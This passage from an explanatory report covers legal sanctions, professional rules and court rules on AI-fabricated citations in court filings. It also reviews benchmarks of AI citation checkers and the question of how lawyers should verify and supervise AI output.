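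If an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. That grace period does not apply when the judge raises the matter, but the judge must order the lawyer to explain why the filing does not breach the rule.

Rule 11 gives lawyers much more room with holdings than with quotations. A quotation is either in the opinion or not, but lawyers often argue about how far a holding reaches, and the rule expressly protects reasonable arguments for extending one. A lawyer who wrote that *Pincay* required the judge to accept the late paper would be misstating the case, but the rule would allow an argument that courts should extend *Pincay* that far. The brief in *Farris* clearly misstated *Washington*, because it got the result backwards.

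State rules of professional conduct also impose a duty of candour, which forbids misleading the court. Most states base their rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), which bind lawyers only once a state adopts them. Under Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. A lawyer who never checked a citation may not have known it was false, but leaving it in place after someone points out the error is a clear breach. Model Rule 1.1, on competence, covers part of the problem of unknowing errors by requiring lawyers to understand the technology they use.

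Two more rules concern supervision. Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers comply with the conduct rules, and Rule 5.3 extends this duty to the supervision of staff and outside help. The Sixth Circuit applied Rule 5.3 to Howe because he had left it to staff to supervise the AI's draft. No licensed lawyer in his office had checked the quotations.

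ABA Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how these duties apply to generative AI. LeanLaw, a legal software company, points out that the opinion creates no new duties. Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, though it gives no figure. It makes sense for checking to depend on the task, since a wrong case in a brainstorming list does little harm. *Farris* gives lawyers less discretion over court filings, because the court told them to examine every citation.

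The leading English authority is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two sets of false citations. A barrister had put five invented cases into a homeless man's claim against a London council. In a separate claim for about £89 million against a bank, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research and filed a list of 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, and they referred the lawyers to their regulators. They thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start any, partly because she was very junior.

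In *Ayinde*, the court also said that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical steps to make sure everyone who provides legal services understands these duties. It said it would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

### New rules on AI

Some courts and regulators want more specific rules. Their progress varies.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
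|---|---|---|
| Florida court rules | A filing must verify that the authorities it cites exist and are accurately cited | Amended in 2026 |
| California Rule of Court 10.430 | Courts that allow generative AI must have a policy on its use, including hallucinated output | In force since September 2025 |
| California conduct rule on candour | Lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed, with comments closed in August 2026 |
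| Texas Civil Rule 13 and appellate rules | Anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval in June 2026, with a final order to follow |
| Fifth Circuit certification | Filers would certify that they had not used generative AI, or that a person had checked its output | Considered and declined |

The wording of the Florida rule comes from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) invited comments until 1 September. The California proposal was still awaiting adoption in late October, according to Demir.

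Unlike the others, California's Rule 10.430 is addressed to the courts themselves. It covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. A separate standard recommends, but does not require, similar checks for judges who use AI in deciding cases. An error like the one in Judge Neals's opinion would fall partly under the rule and partly under the standard, because an intern did the research for a judge's ruling.

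Critics doubt that new rules are needed. LexBlog argues that lawyers should follow the existing ones, which apply to work done by AI just as they apply to work done by a typist or junior associate. That seems right for sanctions under Rule 11, which already requires a reasonable inquiry. The new rules would make more difference to professional discipline, where an express duty to verify would close the gap left by "knowingly", since a lawyer who didn't check could no longer answer that he didn't know. The Texas proposal would also name quotations and holdings, so nobody could argue that it covers only invented cases.

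Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving a federal project to write rules for AI because of concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

The Texas Supreme Court has regulated how lawyers use a technology without regulating the technology itself. On 4 December 2026, it allowed lawyers to use software to transcribe depositions, which are sworn interviews held before trial. Chief Justice Blacklock (2026) wrote in *In re Patrick Hughey* that lawyers may choose any reliable method, and that an opponent who objects must show that the method or the transcript is unreliable. A lawyer who intentionally or recklessly uses a materially wrong transcript risks severe sanctions. Opponents must therefore do much of the work of finding errors, and *Noland* shows that they can miss them.

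### Who bears the blame

Several people usually handle a brief before a judge sees it, but the lawyer who signs it is formally responsible and can't pass the blame to whoever did the research. In *Mata*, LoDuca signed without reading the cases cited. He also asked for more time to respond by telling the judge he was on holiday, when Schwartz was the one away. The judge held both lawyers and their firm jointly liable for the $5,000 penalty.

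In *Cassata*, a New York case about a collapsed house, a junior lawyer apparently used AI to research and write a brief, did not check it, and then falsely denied using AI. Her supervisor said he had believed the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. After a sanctions hearing, Kevins (2026), in *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, imposed penalties of $1,000 on each of two lawyers and $8,000 on the firm, to cover the other side's fees and costs, as reported in Mealey's' *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026).

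In June 2026, another New York court instead gave the lawyer the larger fine. It fined him $8,000 and his firm $2,500 in a trip-and-fall appeal, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026).

Lawyers not admitted in a court often need local counsel, a lawyer who is admitted there and files papers on their behalf. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Local counsel had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. The late arrival reduced his penalty but did not excuse his breach of duty.

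Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' breaches unless the circumstances are exceptional. A policy on AI may help a firm avoid sanctions. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a firm that had such a policy and training for over 200 of its staff. The court did not sanction the firm but ordered one of its lawyers, who chaired its AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself. When told that his quotations did not exist, he had filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

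The orders that Vaquill collected show that how a lawyer responds often matters more than the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) and wrote that she would probably have faced a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar view in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), fining the lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practising before it for six months. In Colorado, a lawyer received a suspension of a year and a day, most of it deferred, after he blamed a legal intern for his own error.

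The largest payment by US lawyers in the database is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which the judge found a cover-up. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. Such sums are rare. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers record a payment, and the median payment is $3,000. Some of these payments are the other side's legal fees, not fines.

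Judges are gentler with people who have no lawyer. New York's state courts dealt with false AI material in at least thirteen cases over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Six of the cases involved self-represented people, and the courts did not impose large fines on them. One said he had no access to specialised legal databases, which is a fair excuse for bad research but a weaker one for citing an opinion that nobody has read. Self-represented people can still be penalised, however. In 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented man's complaint and ordered him to pay the other side's fees.

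Clients can also suffer for their lawyers' mistakes. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered a California lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs and barred him from an insurance case after finding false citations in three filings, so his clients lost the lawyer they had chosen.

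Affable Avenue, a company defending a trademark suit in New York, may have suffered the harshest result so far. Its lawyer, Steven Feldman, three times filed papers containing non-existent cases or misattributed quotations. When another lawyer in the case emailed him about the errors, he replied that he couldn't verify some of the citations because he had given up a research subscription. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla decided to enter default judgment against the company, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). The company lost its whole defence, even though Rule 11 does not allow a judge to fine a client for a lawyer's baseless legal arguments.

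## Can software catch wrong citations?

Some judges now expect lawyers to check the other side's citations as well as their own. In a New York appeal, *Landberg v. City of New York*, Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson criticised a lawyer for not warning the court about false citations in the opponent's brief, according to Black's *Fighting Hallucinations*. Black lists seven commercial tools for checking citations but gives no accuracy figures for any of them. CiteSentinel only confirms that the cited cases are valid, while RealityCheck also looks for misquotations and misstated holdings.

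The simplest checkers extract each reference, look it up in a database and compare the case names. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial in which one such tool caught the fake citations but also marked some real ones as invalid because their style varied. In one case, the brief had shortened "United States Department of Justice", so the names matched by only 71.7%. The reviewer preferred a tool that errs on the side of caution. A check like this would have caught the problem in *Mata*, but not in *Farris*, where every case was real.

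### An agent that checks a brief

Liu and colleagues, who measured how often ChatGPT models fabricate citations, also built LePhantomCite, a test for citation checkers made up of 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers added errors to half of these excerpts. To make a misquotation, for example, they had a model swap a word or two for synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". The other 300 texts are statements of what a case held, written by language models for an earlier study. The researchers checked each one on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. About a quarter of the test's 4,499 citations are wrong.

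The tested checker is a language model running as an agent. It keeps a list of every citation, quotation and stated holding in the text, each marked as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a reference in CourtListener, searching the web, opening an opinion or searching inside it, and then updates the list. It stops after at most 30 steps.

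One excerpt quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited pages 608 and 609. The agent's first lookup failed because it searched by the quoted page. It then searched by the opinion's first page, found the case and confirmed both phrases. CourtListener's copy had no page numbers and a web search didn't settle whether the cited pages were right, so the agent marked the page reference as pending rather than wrong.

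Two numbers describe how well a checker works. Recall is the share of the real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. With GPT-5 as the model, the agent had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55, or 55.0%

Without any tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors, so looking things up helped a lot. But about six in ten of the agent's flags were false alarms, or roughly 120 for every 100 errors in the test.

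The agent would probably do worse on an ordinary brief, since most briefs contain far fewer errors than this test. The test had about three sound citations for each faulty one, so the agent raised about 0.4 false alarms per sound citation. At that rate, if a brief had twenty citations and one was wrong, the agent would have a good chance of catching the error but would also raise seven or eight false alarms. A lawyer who had to investigate eight flags to find one mistake might as well read all twenty cases.

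Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall 62.8%, which gave it the best F1 score in the test, 68.8%. By the same arithmetic, it would raise about one false alarm in the twenty-citation brief, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A court clerk screening hundreds of briefs might prefer Claude Code, but a lawyer about to sign one would probably want GPT-5's higher recall despite the false alarms.

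### Which errors the agents found

The share of errors found depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | What the checker has to do | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Look up the reference | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Look up the reference and compare the names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | Find the exact words in the opinion | 95.2% | 71.7% |
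| Misrepresented content | Read the opinion and interpret it | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | Find the passage in a copy with page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The 83.2% for misrepresented content probably overstates the checker's ability. More than half of these errors come from the 300 model-written holdings, 86% of which were wrong, so a checker that flagged all 300 without reading anything would have scored well on them.

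The scores for wrong pages are low partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Lack of access also causes false alarms. The part of the test used for scoring contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find, many using Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The better agents looked elsewhere. For instance, GPT-5 confirmed *Walters v. Benedict College* by finding another court's opinion that cited it under the same Westlaw number.

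A firm with a Westlaw subscription can check a flagged citation in seconds. People representing themselves file most of the known AI errors, but they usually can't do this, and a commercial search can cost up to $100. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers courts across the country, and a tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume that checking is so easy. Liu and colleagues argue that wider public access to case law would help both people and software check citations better.

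The agents also have simpler faults. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although the typical excerpt had only two citations, and it repeated a lookup in 39.7% of its runs. Real briefs are much harder to get through. The longest one the researchers collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

The agent did find mistakes that nobody had planted. The original briefs contained more than ten human errors, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers first counted the agent's flags on these errors as false alarms, then corrected the answer key.

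### Reading the page

Models can miss wrong citations even when they have the text they need to check them. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested fourteen model set-ups on real citations from court opinions and briefs, some of which Verma had altered. Verma gave the models the necessary text, including the cited page where the citation named one. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the change 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, they detected it 37% to 61% of the time in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

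The models seem to have accepted pages because they were on the right subject. One passage quoted a rule of securities law from a 1993 case about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among the city's casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that isn't on the page. For about two thirds of the altered page references it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" the point, or used similar words. A lawyer who read only the checker's explanation would become more confident in a bad citation.

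An ordinary text search could catch many of these errors. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A checker should therefore use ordinary code for quotations and a language model only for paraphrases.

Verma also tried telling the models to verify the quoted words and the particular page. GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of the sound citations, up from 11.6%. The other models showed the same trade-off.

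A database can show whether a case exists, but experts sometimes disagree about whether it supports a claim. Three legal analysts judged a small sample of Verma's citations, and all three agreed on nine of ten from opinions and eight of ten from briefs. One analyst's answers matched Verma's labels on only 70% of the citations from briefs. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings, and a few of the altered pages may support the claim by chance.

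### Claims the opinion doesn't contain

Another test gave models the whole opinion. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) used 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. A language model wrote short claims about each decision in the style of the bracketed explanations that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". The model then altered the sound claims so that the opinion either contradicted them or contained nothing to support them. Of the resulting 3,396 claims, about a quarter were supported, half were contradicted and a quarter were absent from the opinion.

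Seven models sorted the claims into these three groups, with accuracy ranging from 81% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 97% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash had extracted the real examples that the claims imitate, so familiarity may explain part of its lead.

Despite the high scores, the models accepted 15.4% of the absent claims as supported overall, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Llama accepted almost half of the absent claims. The next table gives the average accuracy for each way of altering a claim.

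| How the claim was altered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changed a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| Reversed the result, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 96% |
| Swapped one name or statute for another in the opinion | 91% |
| Credited the majority's holding to the dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
| Added a plausible detail that the opinion omits | 81% |
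| Described the court as declining to address an argument that nobody had made | 80% |
| Added a relevant precedent that the opinion never cites | 72% |

A checker can find a contradiction in a particular sentence, but to establish that a claim is absent it has to check the whole opinion, and models tend to fill gaps with what they already know. One claim said an appeal was about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gives only the number of the traffic law, but that law does cover leaving the scene, and models often accepted the claim. A lawyer might accept it too, so its label as unsupported is debatable. The habit is still dangerous in a checker, because a claim can be good law in general but have no support in the cited case.

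The models rejected only 2.2% of the sound claims in Demir and Canbaz's test, compared with 4% to 52% in Verma's. Demir and Canbaz took their sound claims from the opinion itself, so the opinion plainly supports them. Practising lawyers often cite a case for a point that takes a step of inference, and a checker is most likely to raise a false alarm on those citations. Verma's result is probably closer to what a law firm would see.

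### Asking a second model

In the New York test, most errors were shared by only a few of the seven models. There were 290 claims that at least three models got wrong, but only eight that all seven got wrong. This suggests comparing two models' answers and having a person check the claims on which they disagree.

Demir tried this on the altered CaseHOLD test, where general-purpose models often picked a holding even though the right one was missing. Demir paired those models with decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious model in the test, is a decision model.

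A user who wants more caution from a decision model can require a higher probability before accepting an answer. The same control is harder to get by asking a general-purpose model how sure it is. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 91% on the items where it wrongly picked a holding.

The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of the 3,720 items that Demir used for this comparison. Demir then accepted its answer only if Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same option. Everything else went to a person. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, and the second model added about 1% to the computing cost.

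The larger drawback is the human time required. Gemini alone caused unnecessary reviews on 3.0% of items, and adding the agreement check raised this to 12.7%. In these reviews, the right holding was already there. For every 1,000 items, the check prevented 90 wrong citations and caused 97 more unnecessary reviews, or about one for each error avoided. People also have to review the items that the software was right to flag, which these percentages leave out.

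Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted lookup. Demir multiplies the wrong citations by a weight and adds the unnecessary reviews:

| Weight of a wrong citation | Gemini alone | With the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a review | 18.4 + 3.0 = 21.4 | 9.4 + 12.7 = 22.1 |
| Five times a review | 92.0 + 3.0 = 95.0 | 47.0 + 12.7 = 59.7 |

Lower scores are better, so the check is worthless at equal weights and clearly worthwhile at five to one. At ten to one, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of the true weight. The weight is probably well above ten for a brief about to go to court, since a lookup takes minutes and a wrong citation can bring a fine and a referral to the bar. The software would then mainly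 show the lawyer, who has to read every cited case anyway, where to start.

Agreement between models also doesn't prove they are right, since both had picked the same wrong holding in the remaining 9.4% of items. Both have learned a great deal of case law, which may lead them to the same mistakes. On a sample of the original test, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time from the case's citation alone, without the surrounding passage. Demir's test also covers only one way a lawyer can lack authority for a claim. The cited case may also come from the wrong court or have since been overruled.

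### Whether to cite the case at all

Citators show whether a case has been overruled, and AI versions now compete with the established ones. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*, reports that the software company Filevine has launched an AI citator together with a brief checker. Filevine's chief executive says the citator performs at least as well as the leading services, a claim that outsiders should test.

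Verma notes that lawyers also weigh whether a case is binding or persuasive and how closely its facts resemble those of their own case. Software could determine whether a case is binding if it had good labels for court and date. Comparing the facts involves the choice between similarities that Levi described, which neither the Princeton test nor the New York one covers.

Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, describes AI's mistakes as ranging from fake cases to "arguments that quietly hurt the client". The tests here do not check for such arguments. A test needs an answer key, and there is none for whether a citation was wise. That depends on the judge, the opponent's likely reply and the rest of the brief, and two good lawyers could reasonably disagree.

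Suppose the lawyer with the late paper cites *Pincay* for the point that a judge may excuse a misread deadline. The case exists, the reference is right and the holding supports the sentence, so every checker described here should approve it. But the opponent can answer that the majority conceded it would probably have upheld a refusal too. *Ahanchian* is the stronger authority for the client, and a checker that examines only the citations in the draft would not detect that it was missing.

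## How should a lawyer supervise these tools?

Because software can't guarantee that a whole brief is correct, the lawyer who signs it has to decide how much to check personally. Published error rates give a rough idea of the risk.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose the late opposition brief cites thirty cases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the best ChatGPT model fabricated 1.23% of its citations and GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one fabricated citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰, where *p* is the rate, or about 31% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one.

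The errors probably aren't independent. A model may invent several cases for the same obscure point, and some briefs contain more obscure points than others. The average stays at 0.37 fabricated citations per brief at the lower rate and 1.97 at the higher, but clustering puts them into fewer briefs. In an extreme case, where the thirty citations fall into ten groups of three and each group is either all real or all fabricated, the chance of at least one fabrication falls to 12% at the lower rate and 49% at the higher. A lawyer who finds one fabricated case should therefore suspect the others cited for the same point.

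These figures leave out real cases cited for claims they don't support, so the total risk is higher. They also come from other people's prompts. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, objects that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a population. A rate can't show whether a particular brief contains a fabricated case, but a firm that files hundreds of briefs can use one to estimate how many will, as long as the tool and the type of work stay the same.

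Williams contrasts this with technology-assisted review, in which software identifies which documents in a fixed set a party must hand over. Lawyers can check a sample to estimate the share the software missed, and courts have accepted the method for over a decade because the legal standard is itself a rate. In a brief, however, a single fabricated case is a failure. If one of thirty citations is fabricated, a lawyer who checks ten at random will miss it two times out of three.

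At the higher rate, even a reviewer who catches nine out of ten fabricated citations leaves an 18% chance that one remains in the brief.

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to check less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". For citations, establishing that basis takes a lot of testing. If a firm checks thirty citations from a tool and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 citations in a row without an error, and the count should restart whenever the provider changes the model. Williams adds that results on one task don't carry over to another, so a tool that has summarised short documents well may still fail at drafting arguments from long ones.

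### Does checking use up the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar in New Zealand, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that AI tools often have negligible net value for lawyers, because every gain in efficiency brings a matching need to check the output by hand. His reasons are that language models have no connection to reality and don't show how they reach an answer, while lawyers have overriding duties of honesty to the court. He calls this claim a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he also thinks automated checks won't remove the burden, because they may have the same faults.

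The legal magazine Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already check everything, including juniors' memos and partners' drafts. It argues that AI only changes when the checking happens, and that editing a decent draft is quicker than writing one. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no timing data, that people make mistakes too, and that many litigators don't read the cases they cite.

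That last point supports Yuvaraj's argument more than it weakens it. Suppose a tool saves six hours of research and drafting on the thirty-case brief, and reading a case takes fifteen minutes. If the lawyer would have read all thirty cases without the tool, the reading adds no time and she saves the full six hours. If she would have read ten and copied the other twenty from old briefs, reading all thirty adds five hours. The tool then saves her one hour, and the saving is that small only because she would otherwise have cited twenty cases without reading them.

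A lawyer with over thirty years in practice objected in a comment on the Slaw article that it can take a long time to establish that an invented case doesn't exist. The lookup is quick for someone with a commercial database. The larger burden comes afterwards, when the lawyer has to find a real authority for the point or give up the point.

The same reader raised the harder problem of checking for what the tool left out. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a misquotation, from errors of omission, such as a missing controlling case. A reviewer can find errors of commission by comparing the draft with its sources. Williams argues that the only way to find omissions is to redo the work, which is slightly too strong. A lawyer can look for them much faster by checking later decisions that cite the leading case, or by reading the relevant chapter of a treatise. Yuvaraj's argument is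 strongest here, though, because neither method proves that nothing is missing.

The best field evidence comes from judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani rulings and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as the second group did. They also moved away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to check, towards tasks like improving or summarising a text.

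A district with a typical share of these trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. The judges evidently still saved time after whatever checking they did. But appeals are a rough measure of quality, and the researchers didn't count how many of the tool's errors the judges caught. The result fits the view of Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

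### How well do people check?

To judge whether people rely on a tool appropriately, researchers need to measure both how often users accept its correct output and how often they catch its errors. They have measured these rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, but Williams found no study that measures how often lawyers catch the errors of legal AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers have found it among people using AI for medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result. Lawyers are unusually accountable, which should help, but the sanctions cases show that accountability isn't always enough.

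*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. Finding a fabrication may teach people to check, but it could also be that students who check more find more fabrications. What people say about their checking may also not match what they do.

Legal professionals sometimes disregard software instead of relying on it too much. Many American courts use an older kind of software that gives judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on these scores and finds that they have usually changed judges' decisions little. In Virginia, judges departed from the scores selectively, towards leniency for young defendants and away from it for Black defendants. An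 earlier study estimated that about half of the practitioners who had to use such tools complied only formally. Over-reliance is probably more likely with research tools, because a judge can compare a risk score with a view they already hold, while someone reading a fluent paragraph on unfamiliar law has no such view to check it against.

Individual failures are harder to interpret. Two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, had to withdraw rulings that contained errors such as made-up quotations, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, attributes this to automation bias. But the New Jersey opinion, by Judge Neals, went out before the usual review, so it doesn't show how well people check. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a clearer example of automation bias from Turkey, where an enforcement office preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents.

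### Interfaces that help a reviewer

How a tool presents its output affects how fast people can review it. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and asked them to find passages and judge the quality of the complaint. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI-highlighted passages, and others saw both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary made no difference, and both together saved less time than highlighting alone. Two of the four researchers work for Thomson Reuters, but the result doesn't look like advertising because it favours one form of AI help over another.

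Highlighting keeps the reader in the source, while a summary is another text to check. That may explain the result, although the students were looking for passages in a complaint, not trying to catch false statements. In an earlier experiment by Norkute and colleagues, two legally trained employees had a task closer to checking, which was to review AI summaries of complaints for correctness. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut their time per document from 148 to 83 seconds and made them trust the summaries more. The added speed and trust help only if reviewers still catch the errors.

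*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that points reviewers to likely errors in a summary of a deposition, whose transcript can run to hundreds of pages. The prototype has a language model list every important fact in the transcript with its page and line. It then compares the summary with the list, marks each fact as present, partly present or missing, and highlights claims whose citations don't fully support them. In one example, a summary listed a life insurance policy as worth $10 million, but the cited lines gave the amount without mentioning life insurance. Reviewers can click through to the testimony, and they decide on every edit.

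This design addresses omissions, which a lawyer can't detect by reading the summary alone. It works because a transcript is a closed document, so a complete list of its facts is at least possible. Nobody can list every authority a legal brief might have cited. The model that makes the list can overlook a fact, and the prototype will then never show it as missing. Farzi and colleagues don't report a test with users.

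### A firm with a policy

The lawyer who "corrected" false quotations by removing the quotation marks worked at Richards, Layton & Finger in Delaware. As Brinsa describes, the firm's July 2025 AI policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. The lawyer was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to help draft and condense the brief. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without reading the authorities or rechecking the citations after their review.

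The opponents reported the false citations and quotations on 27 January 2026, and he filed the "corrected" brief the next day. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that a company's managers nearly always have a financial stake in line with its interests. That case is about using a company's money for personal benefit and does not contain the idea. When the opponents pointed out the remaining errors, he answered that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the opponents should have discussed the errors with him first.

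In July, in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that a lawyer can't meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She asked the lawyer to explain:

- who had typed the prompts, and how the output got into the brief;
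- what instructions the paralegal had received, and which database the checkers used;
- whether any lawyer had checked the cited text, and whether the checkers' corrections reached the final version;
- whether he had read the opinions himself before filing the correction.

A firm could answer these questions easily if it kept a short record as it worked. In November, Will fined only the lawyer. She treated the firm's policy and training as exceptional circumstances that excused it from joint responsibility. She didn't order more training because the lawyer had taken several courses and helped run the firm's own.

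In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case from June 2026, a lawyer at another firm filed hallucinated material despite the firm's written policy. Williams uses *Withers* to argue that policies require verification without specifying how much a given tool and task need. This criticism is fair for legal analysis or completeness, but it doesn't explain the Delaware failure, because nobody needed an error rate to know that someone had to open *Perconti*. The Delaware firm's policy required a review, but the lawyer with the experience to do it had passed the checking to others.

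A better rule would require a named lawyer to read each cited case after the last substantial edit, because any later rewriting, by a person or a tool, produces sentences that nobody has compared with the source. Whoever corrects an error should work from the court's opinion rather than from the sentence in the brief.

### Dividing the work

According to Williams, a lawyer has five options when a tool's output takes a lot of work to check. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, split it and use the tool only for the parts she can check, check everything, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk when she signs. The duties permit all of these, though some may expose her to liability. The law firm Steptoe reports that a British legal taskforce warned in July 2026 that lawyers could also be liable for refusing to use AI.

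Splitting the work makes the most sense for legal research, because its parts differ so much in how easily a lawyer can check them.

| Task | What the tool can do | What to check, and against what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Suggest cases, rules and search terms | That each exists, in a legal database; what is missing, through a citator and a treatise | The researching lawyer decides when to stop looking |
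| Stating the law | Draft the rule and summarise holdings | Each sentence and quotation, against the opinion or the current text of the rule | The lawyer who signs |
| Checking later treatment | Point out later cases that may limit or overrule | The citator's flag, then the later opinion itself | The lawyer who signs |
| Applying the law to the facts | Set out arguments for each side and ask for missing facts | Every fact, against the client's file, the emails and the docket | The lawyer handling the case |
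| Predicting the judge | Count and summarise past rulings | The orders behind the count, and the experience of lawyers who appear there | The lawyer handling the case, who should treat it as an estimate |
| Choosing strategy | List options and likely replies | The client's aims and budget; no database settles it | The lawyer proposes, and the client decides the aims |
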